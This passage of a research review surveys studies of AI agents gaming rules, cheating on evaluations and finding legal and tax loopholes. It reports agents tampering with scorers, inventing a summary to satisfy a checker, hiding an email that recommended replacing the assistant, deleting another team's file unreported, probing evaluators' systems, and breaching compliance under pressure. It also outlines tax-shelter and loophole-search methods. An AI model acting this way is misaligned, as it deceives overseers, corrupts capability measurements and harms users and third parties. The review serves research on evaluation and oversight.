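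Small changes within one benchmark can matter almost as much. Phan and colleagues found cheating rates from 11% to 78% across nine agents in CheatBench. Cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence of an existing chess task to ask for a demonstration of ability instead of a win against the best chess programs. Replacing the software that connects Muse Spark 1.3 to its tools raised that model's average cheating rate from 42% to 97%. They warn that a low score shows only that an agent ignored the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

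An average over many models also goes out of date quickly. In the study by Ozer and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, cheated in 97% of attempts, while GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September, did not cheat in any. Developers may have trained the newer model not to cheat, or it may have recognised the test, in which case its behaviour in real work would remain unknown.

Adding people to such a study would be fairly simple. Ozer and colleagues' assignments include checking for leap years and counting vowels, which any programmer can do, and a researcher could pay participants only when all five tests pass. The main expense would be paying the participants. The 2,220 new agent attempts took about 11 hours on one computer and cost $122, which would not pay for many hours of a programmer's time.

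## Can language models find loopholes in real laws?

Testing AI on legal loopholes costs even more than testing it on code, because usually only an expert can tell whether a scheme would work. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) assembled 36 known US tax strategies into a dataset called Shelter Check, and each strategy took at least nine hours of expert time. Many American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour, and at that rate the work would cost more than $324,000.

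### Shelter Check

*Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) had already proposed using AI to find tax strategies so that Congress or the Treasury could close them first. Of the 36 strategies, 29 come from the Internal Revenue Service's public list of transactions it considers abusive. The rest come from court cases, an IRS news release and two widely publicised flaws in the 2017 tax reform. The IRS describes these schemes vaguely to avoid giving taxpayers a recipe, so the experts had to work out the steps themselves.

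For each strategy, the dataset contains the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's starting position, the goals, the steps and a legal analysis. In one case, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20, and the goal is to let an American taxpayer claim the $80 loss. The experts also wrote a sabotaged step for each strategy, and the strategy fails if that step replaces a real one.

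In the step-filling test, models had to fill 144 gaps, each a single step missing from a strategy. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 3, with 3 for an answer that meant the same as the missing step. The best models scored 3 on slightly over half of the gaps. This may understate their ability, since a different step that also worked would have lost marks.

Writing a whole strategy was harder. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave two older models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only the legal texts, the starting position and the goals. A tax expert graded the results and gave full marks to any strategy that worked under the texts supplied and was commercially realistic, even if it differed from the known one. o1-preview earned full marks on 11 of the 36 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7. However, the experts had already picked the useful passages out of hundreds of thousands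 of pages of tax law, which a model working alone would have to do itself.

One of o1-preview's successes appears to be new. The researchers found no precedent for it when they searched court decisions and IRS documents. In outline, a shared fund makes two opposite bets, so one loses about as much as the other gains. One participant then receives most of the loss for tax purposes, while the others receive most of the gain.

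The strategy got full marks in Shelter Check, but the same researchers later called it "probably a loser in court and likely a reportable transaction", in an article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026). Full marks therefore don't guarantee that a court would accept a strategy. A strategy that would lose in court can still save money if the taxpayer isn't audited, and American taxpayers can often avoid penalties if they disclose a strategy and have a reasonable legal basis for it. But the IRS is much more likely to notice a transaction that has to be reported.

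### Recognising a strategy that fails

Anyone who uses a model to search for loopholes also needs a way to discard bad ideas. Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked four models whether each strategy was potentially viable, first in its original form and then with the sabotaged step. An expert would have rejected every sabotaged version.

| Model | Original strategies called viable (of 36) | Sabotaged strategies called viable (of 36) |
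|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 31 |

The first three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When asked whether a strategy was correct, a stricter standard than viable, they rejected all 36 sabotaged versions. The researchers had kept rewriting the sabotaged steps until the models rejected all of them, so the perfect score is not evidence of skill.

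Even an unreliable filter saves some work. Suppose o3 screens o1-preview's 36 strategies, of which 11 work, and makes errors at the rates in the table. It would pass about 11 strategies that work and 8 that don't, so a lawyer would check about 19 instead of 36. The saving might be smaller in practice, because a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot than a deliberately sabotaged step. When models graded complete strategies written by other models, their grades had a rank correlation of at most 0.48 with the expert's. The models of 2025 could reduce the work of searching for loopholes, but an expert still had to check the results.

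Nobody appears to have published Shelter Check results for 2026 models. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, but its 193 tax questions test a different skill from inventing a tax shelter. AI has improved so much since 2025 that the Shelter Check scores are best treated as a minimum. No computer can reliably check whether a court would accept a tax strategy, so this skill is harder to train than coding, and it is hard to guess how much higher a current model would score.

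### Translating the law and searching it

Computer programs can search for flaws exhaustively when the rules are in a formal language. *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft using a model checker, a tool based on mathematical logic, to catch faults in the software that connects Windows to printers and graphics cards. Unlike software, a tax code isn't written in a formal language, so somebody has to translate it first.

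For the prototype in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Peter Fratrič and two colleagues translated a small part of the law by hand. Their test case was the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, the profit-shifting scheme that Schneier cites. They described each company in a group by a few facts, such as where it was based, where its managers were, who owned it, and which patents it owned or licensed.

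The group could change these facts through three actions, which were creating a subsidiary, licensing a patent and transferring one. The researchers wrote the legal conditions and effects of each action as rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and labelled each rule with its legal source. This let the program handle differences between countries. For example, a company's location depends on where its managers run it under the British tradition, but on where it operates under the European tradition.

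The program then calculated what the group would keep after tax. Each country brought in a fixed revenue, such as $300 million in Germany, and the owner of a patent could charge a licensee 90% of the licensee's revenue. A German subsidiary that licensed the patent from another company in the group would therefore pay that company $270 million. If the fee was deductible, only the remaining $30 million would be taxable in Germany.

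The search began with one American parent company that owned a patent. In each of up to 50 rounds, the program chose 1,000 partial plans and extended them with further actions. It favoured short plans at first and gradually gave more weight to profitable ones. It chose partly at random, so the results included ordinary plans as well as good ones.

To find loopholes, the researchers compared only the plans that earned revenue in all four countries where the group did business. After-tax profits fell into distinct levels, whereas they would have been about the same if the law were neutral about how a group arranged its companies. At the most profitable level, two provisions of Dutch tax law each appeared about 2.9 times per plan, compared with 0.6 or less at the other levels, which pointed to the Dutch half of the scheme.

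Counting provisions did not clearly reveal the Irish half, so the researchers used a second program, which learns logical rules from examples. It found that in profitable plans, an Irish company managed from Bermuda typically licensed a patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the others. About 83% of the plans that matched the learned rules were highly profitable.

Such a search has advantages over asking a language model. It does not depend on whether anyone has written about the loophole before, and a lawyer can check the source of each step. But the researchers knew which scheme they wanted to find and encoded the laws behind it, so the prototype mainly shows that the method can recover a loophole when the relevant laws have been encoded. It could not have found one in a provision that nobody had encoded.

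Translation is laborious partly because legal language is ambiguous. Fratrič and colleagues sensibly let users add alternative interpretations as separate rules, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If 20 clauses each have two plausible meanings, there are more than a million versions of the law to search.

The prototype used about a dozen legal sources. Its designers called translation the main bottleneck because language models could not yet take it over. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) did find that models could help turn parts of the US tax code into Prolog, although GPT-4o struggled to spot an inconsistency in the law without an expert's guidance.

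Researchers are still working on translating statutes into code automatically, for example in *Law And Order* (2026). Newer models write much better code, so a first draft of the translation is probably easier to produce now. But a program can run without errors and still misstate the law, so a lawyer has to compare it with the statute.

A computer can also learn to exploit formal rules by trial and error. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) placed simulated plaintiffs and defendants under coded rules of court procedure. These simulated parties found ways to raise an opponent's costs or put pressure on the court's schedule without breaking the rules. The result is less surprising because their training score explicitly rewarded raising the other side's costs, but it does show that a legal process can be gamed even when every individual move is valid.

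### How SocioHack works

The SocioHack benchmark avoids the translation problem by leaving the rules in ordinary language. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* introduced the benchmark in June 2026. It contains 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real rules, including insider trading regulations, airline ticket conditions and the NBA's salary cap. In each of these 32 cases, people had found loopholes, and the rules were later amended to try to close them. The researchers removed those amendments and kept them as an answer key.

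Another 20 systems are synthetic. GPT-5.1 wrote them around planted loopholes, and people checked and refined them. The last 20 are fictional versions of the synthetic ones, with the same structure but set in places such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance.

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. For each rule system, it saw the text of the rules, its role and a list of what earned points. As an airline passenger, for example, it got one point for every dollar saved and fifty for reaching the destination. The instructions did not mention loopholes. Each round of training had five steps:

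1. The model wrote six strategies in ordinary language.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched each strategy to actions on a hidden list, estimated the consequences from hidden rules, and calculated a score.
3. A strategy that broke an existing patch got no reward. Any other valid strategy got 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six.
4. Training made strategies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
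5. Gemini wrote a patch against each successful exploit, and the patch became part of the rules for the next round.

Suppose the best score so far is 100. Five new strategies score 120, 90, 80, 60 and 40, and a sixth breaks a patch. If the ranks are evenly spaced, the rewards are 2, 1.25, 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The average is about 0.92, so training strengthens the first three strategies and weakens the others. With six strategies per round, ten rounds produce 60 for each rule system.

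The researchers compared this with three methods that generated the same number of strategies without training the model. One-shot sampling generated all 60 strategies at once. Repeated prompting showed the model the growing list of patches. Evolutionary search had the model combine and alter its best strategies. In the table, recall is the share of the later amendments, or of the planted answers, that at least one strategy anticipated. Precision is the share of strategies that matched any amendment.

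| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, synthetic rules | Recall, fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On real rules, training did best on both measures. The percentages are consistent with ten amendments per rule system, or 320 in total. If that is the count, training matched 196 amendments and one-shot sampling matched 172. The gain is useful, but most of the ability existed before training. On the fictional rules, training did 8.5 percentage points worse than one-shot sampling.

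Four other small models, trained the same way, matched between 46% and 52% of the amendments to real rules. This shows that other models can find loopholes too, but the researchers did not report how these models did without training, so it is unclear whether training made them better at it.

### Penalties, self-criticism and patches

Heavier penalties hardly helped, which is one of the paper's most worrying findings. The researchers multiplied every penalty in the scoring by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed recall. Even at 20 times the original penalties, the model found most of the loopholes it had found before.

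The reward formula may explain much of this. Suppose an exploit earns 500 points and incurs a 10-point penalty, while an honest plan earns 200. Multiplying the penalty by 20 lowers the exploit's score to 300, but it still ranks first and so receives the same reward. A penalty affects training only if it changes the ranking or stops a strategy from beating the previous best. Recall also includes loopholes that the model found once and then abandoned. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that penalties did not stop the model from discovering loopholes, but weak evidence about whether fines would stop an agent from using them.

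Other attempts to restrain the training also had little effect. On three of the real rule systems, average recall was 70% without any restraint and 57% with the most effective one, which made the model's answers less varied. The results fluctuated widely, with recall on the insider trading rules going from 30% to 60% and back to 30% as the variety increased, so the smaller differences mean little.

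The researchers also asked the model whether the strategies it had found were exploitative, and it flagged only 37% of them. It was better at spotting strategies that mentioned law or ethics than those that relied on unclear procedures. The model often refused when the researchers asked directly for a way to hack the system, but almost never when they asked for a high score. These results are good reasons not to rely on such a model to identify or refuse to produce exploitative strategies. A stronger model or a human reviewer might catch more, but the researchers tested neither.

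For five of the real rule systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Later amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 80% |

New loopholes appeared throughout, and the paper concludes that patching does not lead to stability. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit without removing the underlying problem, so the model reworded the strategy to comply. Amendments drafted by people have the same weakness. The rewording also means that the 65 "unique" airline loopholes are probably variations on far fewer ideas.

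The patches also seem to have worked better than the paper's conclusion suggests. In most of the five systems, scores declined after their peak. By the last round, no strategy passed in four of the systems, and only about one in six passed in the fifth. The number of loopholes grew while their value to the model fell, and a regulator would care more about the value. But the simulated regulator had a large advantage because it patched every successful exploit before the next round began, whereas a legislature that takes three years to respond would face many rounds of exploitation first.

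### The drug patent case

One of the paper's examples is the Hatch-Waxman Act, the American law on generic drugs. Under the original version, a drug company could delay a generic competitor's approval for 30 months by suing it over a patent, and companies found ways to obtain several delays in a row. In 2003, Congress limited them to one delay. Companies also paid generic makers to stay off the market, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such payments could violate antitrust law.

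The patches in the simulation followed the order of the real reforms, then continued into reforms that are still only proposals. The first patch closed the loophole of repeated delays, and the next ones restricted payments for delay. Later patches dealt with companies that prolong a monopoly by slightly changing a drug, a practice that Congress had considered restricting but had not by 2026.

The models may have recalled these decades of legal history rather than reasoned their way through them, since both the history and the debate about the proposed reforms were public long before the models were trained. Gemini also wrote the patches, so their order may partly reflect the information about drug law in its training data. The researchers call the match with history a tendency, not a guarantee, and describe only this example in detail.

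### How much the model could have remembered

Memory of known loopholes could account for much of the result on real rules. In the airline example, the model proposed "hidden city" ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. Travellers have discussed this trick under the same name for years. In the 100-round run, the best score on the airline rules came in round 0, before any training in that run, and the best score on the credit card rules came in round 1.

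The fictional rules are a better test, because the model can't have read about loopholes in an invented alliance. With one-shot sampling, it still anticipated 60.60% of the planted answers, so remembering famous cases cannot explain the whole ability. The model may have recognised familiar kinds of trick, since the researchers built the fictional rules around ten standard types of loophole, such as staying just below a threshold. But human advisers also apply old tricks to new rules, so this ability would still be useful to anyone who wants to game a law.

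The results on fictional rules are better evidence that language models can find loopholes than they are for the paper's claim about training. If training were the main source of the skill, it should not have done worse than one-shot sampling on unfamiliar rules. One result does support the claim about training. When a model was trained only on the real rules and tested on the planted ones, its best version beat direct training by more than 15 percentage points on both planted sets. That would put it above 67% on the fictional rules, ahead of every other method. The researchers saved several versions during training and reported the best, which inflates the result, but it still suggests that practice on real rules can teach a general skill.

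### What counts as finding a loophole

A language model also decided whether each strategy matched an amendment. The researchers compared 100 of these decisions with human labels, and 93 agreed. That is good agreement, especially since two human annotators working separately agreed on only 83. But the model and the annotators judged only whether the strategy targeted the weakness that the amendment addressed, not whether it was legal or would have made money.

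The 90.85% precision is less impressive than it sounds, because a strategy counts as a match if it anticipates any one of the amendments. A plan that combines many tricks therefore has many chances to match. One airline plan matched nine of the ten amendments. It also included advice not to link frequent flyer accounts to such bookings. The airline could suspend those accounts if a passenger broke its conditions, so some of the plan's advice is closer to hiding a breach than to gaming a rule.

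The simulator is less reliable than the judge. When it recorded at least one action for a strategy, both human annotators accepted its reading only 74% of the time, and every reward depended on those readings. The model might therefore have learned to exploit the simulator instead of the rules. The researchers tested this by showing the model pairs of plans and asking which the simulator would score higher. The model was right 53.7% of the time, which makes deliberate exploitation unlikely but doesn't rule out unintentional reward hacking.

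No lawyer tried the same task, so SocioHack cannot show that models are better than people at finding loopholes. The answer key may even guarantee people a perfect score, because it consists of repairs to loopholes that people had mostly found first. The model might be faster and cheaper, however. It needed 60 attempts per rule system, whereas people sometimes took years to find and publicise the same loopholes.

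*Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites SocioHack as evidence that frontier models, the most capable ones available, are "exceptionally good at finding legal loopholes", but the experiment did not test any frontier model. The essay fairly points out that the result is impressive for such a small model, and that the cost of finding loopholes may soon fall quickly. It also argues, much as Schneier did, that this cost protects many areas of law. If so, a model that finds mostly familiar tricks could do considerable damage by making them available to people who could never afford a lawyer.

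There is little evidence that models can find loopholes nobody has found before, which would be a bigger change. After near-duplicates were removed, 12.8% of the trained model's strategies for real rules matched no known amendment. Some of these may be new loopholes, and others may be useless. Another model gave the trained model's strategies an average feasibility score of 2.8 out of 4, but no legal expert checked whether the unmatched ones would work.

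### A test that memory cannot pass

*Legal Zero-Days* made it harder for models to rely on memory by testing them on newly created flaws. Lawyers took real statutes on subjects such as food safety and citizenship and made small changes that looked harmless but broke something important. In one case, they altered some definitions so that the law no longer covered conduct it was meant to prohibit. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write. Models received shortened versions of the original and altered laws and had to find the serious problem.

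The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. The paper says that this is well below what legal experts would achieve, but it doesn't report testing any experts. The scoring was also strict, because each puzzle had only one correct answer and a model got no credit for finding a different flaw. The models date from mid-2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

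The 10% here and the 61% in SocioHack differ partly because they measure different things. A Legal Zero-Days score is the chance of finding one particular flaw in one attempt, while SocioHack allowed 60 attempts and gave credit for many different flaws. If a model had a 10% chance of finding a given flaw on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would find the flaw within 60 attempts more than 99% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a statute once will probably misunderstand it again. But a low success rate offers little protection if a model can easily make many attempts and somebody can recognise the one that works.

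A more convincing experiment would use laws passed after the models' training ended. Lawyers and current models would look for loopholes under the same conditions, and other lawyers would grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. As a simpler first step, the Internal Revenue Service could rerun the original tests on the models of 2026, since its researchers already have all 36 Shelter Check strategies, 31 of which are not public.

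## Do AI agents game rules without being asked?

Few studies give agents a job under a weak rule, say nothing about loopholes, and observe what the agents do. Most studies of "cheating" count breaches together with gaming, and many forbid the shortcut, so taking it is a breach rather than gaming.

### Giving away some gold rings

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Jio Choi and two colleagues told models to keep as many gold rings as possible, but also to comply with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some gold rings". A model could hand over several, refuse, or exploit a loophole by handing over exactly one, which satisfies the word "some" but defeats the user's purpose.

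Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave away only one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash often did the same. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models usually gave more. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference, because all the larger models answered "more than one" when asked separately what the user wanted.

Llama and Gemini gave away one object regardless of how many they had or the object's price, whereas a person would probably be more generous with 10,000 pencils than with ten gold rings. The researchers also used 36 stories from earlier research on people, in which the request came from a boss, a colleague or a subordinate. The speaker's rank affects how people use loopholes, but it had no consistent effect on the models.

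A second experiment used a tax law with ambiguous word order. For example, the law might say that clients pay 30% if they live in Texas and are married or have donated to charity, and 10% otherwise. An unmarried donor in New York would pay 30% if donating is enough by itself, but 10% if the higher rate applies only to people in Texas. The researchers also swapped the two rates, so a model that always read the sentence the same way would get its client the lower rate half the time. A model could do better only by changing its reading to suit the client.

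Among the commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the ambiguity most often, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, though even Claude fell far short of exploiting every case. The tax result is hard to interpret because many models answered that the government would prefer the client to pay less, some citing the Laffer curve, the idea that high tax rates can reduce revenue. A card game with the same ambiguity avoids this problem, and the three models ranked in the same order there.

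The researchers didn't tell these models to look for a loophole, but they did give them a goal that conflicted with the user's. A human shop assistant told to hoard the rings might also hand over only one. The experiment therefore applies best to an agent whose employer has told it to keep refunds low and also to help customers. It doesn't show whether a model without such a goal would interpret instructions against the user's interests.

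EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* more directly compares how models behave when they are and aren't asked to look for exploits. The researchers trained two open models on examples of exploits in programming tasks, then tested them on 13 new kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Because of the training, these rates are a poor guide to how ordinary models behave. But the two models were equally good at finding exploits and differed at least fivefold in using them unasked, so tests of whether a model can find exploits, such as the legal ones, cannot replace tests of whether it uses them unasked.

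### Agents under the law

Three benchmarks test whether agents obey legal or regulatory rules. All three measure breach.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed agents in fictional European organisations and gave them harmless requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully. The requests covered subjects such as data protection, copyright and discrimination. A program then checked the settings each agent chose for its tools against a list based on EU law. Of the seven models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted lawfully most often, in 55.3% of runs, and Qwen3 14B least often, in 38.1%.

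To test whether the agents acted this way because they didn't know the law, the researchers put the relevant articles into Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions, with an order to comply. This made a negligible difference, though they tried it on only one model and the margins of error were wide. The result suggests that the model either failed to connect the article with the setting or prioritized finishing the request over complying, neither of which would be gaming.

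The benchmark may also make agents look worse than they are. It excludes any run in which the agent never used the necessary tool, so an agent that refrained from using it because the request looked unlawful would get no credit. In the worst category, only about 30% of runs remained after this exclusion.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, added social pressure. AI models built the scenarios in their benchmark, MAC-Bench, from 847 rules in privacy laws, the EU's AI Act and security standards. Every agent had a compliance charter in its instructions. In the hardest condition, the person making the request claimed high rank and set a tight deadline. Twelve models scored 18.2% to 52.1% for compliance in that condition, while completing 81.5% to 98.2% of their tasks. The compliance score weights each broken rule by severity, so it isn't the share of runs without a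 breach.

Zhao and colleagues also tested six of the models without pressure, and all six scored above 94%, so ignorance cannot explain these breaches. Claims of authority alone lowered that score by 49 percentage points on average, and urgency alone by 35. When a supposed superior made the request, GPT-5's score fell from 99.1% to 40.2%, while Claude 3.5's fell from 99.2% to 78.5%.

However, someone who claims to be the chief executive and tells an agent to skip a security check has more or less asked for the breach. MAC-Bench is therefore better evidence that agents obey people they shouldn't than that they misbehave on their own. Human employees also defer to bosses, and the study did not compare agents with humans.

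How a company organises its agents also mattered. GPT-4o scored 72.1% when it worked alone and 38.5% in a hierarchy where one agent assigned parts of the job to others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent attended to its own part and none kept track of the whole policy.

The third benchmark tests much newer models. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave trading agents $100,000 in a simulated market and asked for 30 decisions over ten days. Each prompt stated the rules, such as a ban on trading a share whose price had moved more than 10% that day. A program blocked any order that broke a rule, so the study measured attempted violations.

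| Model | Orders that broke a trading rule | Sessions with no orders | Orders that broke a rule, in sessions with orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.0% | 42.5% | 13.9% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8% | 17.2% | 14.3% |

The published averages, in the first column of figures, count a session without orders as having no breaches. GPT-6 Astra looks the most obedient largely because it often placed no orders. The last column divides each average by the share of sessions that had orders, and on that measure the three models are about equal. All the figures come from completed sessions, and Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, completed only 77% of its sessions.

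An agent can cite a rule and still break it. In one recorded decision from an earlier round of the experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a share had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and declared the order compliant. The program blocked the order, so the agent gained nothing. This looks more like a failure to apply the rule than an attempt to get round it.

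Instructions about risk had a large effect on how often orders were rejected. The program rejected 14.6% of GPT-6 Astra's orders for any reason, including lack of cash, when the prompt described it as an aggressive trader, compared with 3.2% when the prompt described it as a conservative one. In a third of the planned sessions, the prompt included an instruction to seek profit while avoiding detection. This is close to asking for misconduct, but it had no consistent effect on the rejection rate.

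### Eight tasks with a shortcut

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closer to measuring gaming in everyday work. It uses eight settings in which an agent could score well by doing something its employer would not want. In one, an agent had to complete several tasks, but the description file for one of them was empty. The agent knew that a program would check only whether every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

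In another setting, a sales agent was short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and could reach it only by recording invalid sales. An email assistant could hide a message that recommended replacing the assistant with a better one. A customer service agent could withhold its feedback link from angry customers. Since agents sometimes omit the link by accident, the researchers measured how much more often they omitted it for angry customers than for friendly ones. An agent that left out the link for 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones would score 20%.

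These settings involve several kinds of conduct. The customer service instructions told the agent to share the link, so withholding it broke those instructions. Two programming settings included a test that expected a wrong answer, as in the assignments Ozer and colleagues used. An agent that satisfied the faulty test may only have been obeying a bad rule. The invented summary is a much clearer case of gaming, because it met the checker's condition but was useless to a reader.

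Every model gamed the rules at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often.

The most important result comes from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others.

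Comparing models within pairs is much more convincing than comparing unrelated models, since both models in a pair have the same starting point. But some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to game them, so part of the increase reflects ability. The researchers also had no access to the training of the leading commercial models, so they could not tell whether models repeat tricks that training had rewarded or whether training makes them pursue any stated score more single-mindedly. Better graders would help much more if models are repeating rewarded tricks.

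Telling the agents not to use the specific shortcut reduced the rate of gaming for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting the rate fell almost to zero, which suggests that those agents had been unsure what their employer would accept. The instruction helped much less in the programming settings, where agents that still used the shortcut were now breaching an explicit instruction. In real work, an employer would have to think of a shortcut before forbidding it.

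### Cheating on tests of ability

Evaluators who test models' abilities have also had to count how often the models cheat. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives models cybersecurity tests in which they must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. Each test limits where the agent may go. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as acting outside the task's scope or doing something the rules explicitly forbid, so its figures combine rule-gaming with rule-breaking.

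All five models attempted to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of attempted cheating of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. The fifth model was Claude Mythos Preview. With samples of this size, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

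AISI found no clear trend between capability and the rate of attempted cheating, and concluded that a developer's training methods matter as well as a model's ability. AISI believes it caught every attempt that would have affected its published results, but the true rate of attempts may be higher because the AI monitor that reads the records misses some. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have thought the act was allowed. An agent told to break into one computer but not another could more easily misunderstand what is allowed than an agent given a bookkeeping task.

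In the most extreme case, AISI had mistakenly set a task that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually used an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Models probably cheat more on impossible tasks than on possible ones, but companies also set impossible tasks by mistake.

Cheating can also make a test useless. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts both exploiting bugs in the test and using methods the task forbids as cheating. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

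| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust, and relied instead on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A rule that applies stricter safeguards above some level of ability depends on measuring that ability reliably, which the agent's behavior prevented in this case.

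Telling a model not to cheat can have little effect. Rogero reproduces a table from METR's 2025 work in which a model cheated on one task in 80% of runs. When the prompt told it not to cheat, the rate was still 80%. The model cheated in 95% of runs when told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and in 70% when told "Please do not reward hack."

In a larger experiment, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and found a stronger effect. Under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden acts and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, even though the rules now clearly forbade it, and the prompt seemed to increase cheating in four. But each model had only 23 runs under each prompt, so one or two more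 runs with cheating could produce an apparent increase.

Other audits have found very little cheating. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, searched records from the 40 tasks of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, for cases where an agent had found the answer online. They found three for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for nine other models. Kouremetis tested newer models and also counted agents that took answers from the testing system itself, so the two results are compatible, but quoting only the 33% or only these few cases would be misleading.

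Rogero's September review is a useful guide to the original sources, but it is a collection of striking incidents, so it cannot show how common cheating is. The findings it reports differ on whether more capable models cheat more. The coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench also found that they generally do, except for Anthropic's Claude models. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found that more capable models cheat less.

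One of the review's examples shows how much the answer depends on the definition of rule-gaming. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix known faults in real software. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out. That defeats the purpose of the test, which is to measure skill. But programmers look up solutions every day, and unless the instructions forbid it, a customer with a broken program would usually be glad of a fix that already exists.

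### Models that rarely cheat

The best evidence that cheating is avoidable comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. On 1 December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages results from 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

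| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, so it too combines gaming and breach. In one scenario, the agent had to free space on storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This is gaming in the strict sense, because the agent did free the space, but in a way nobody could have wanted.

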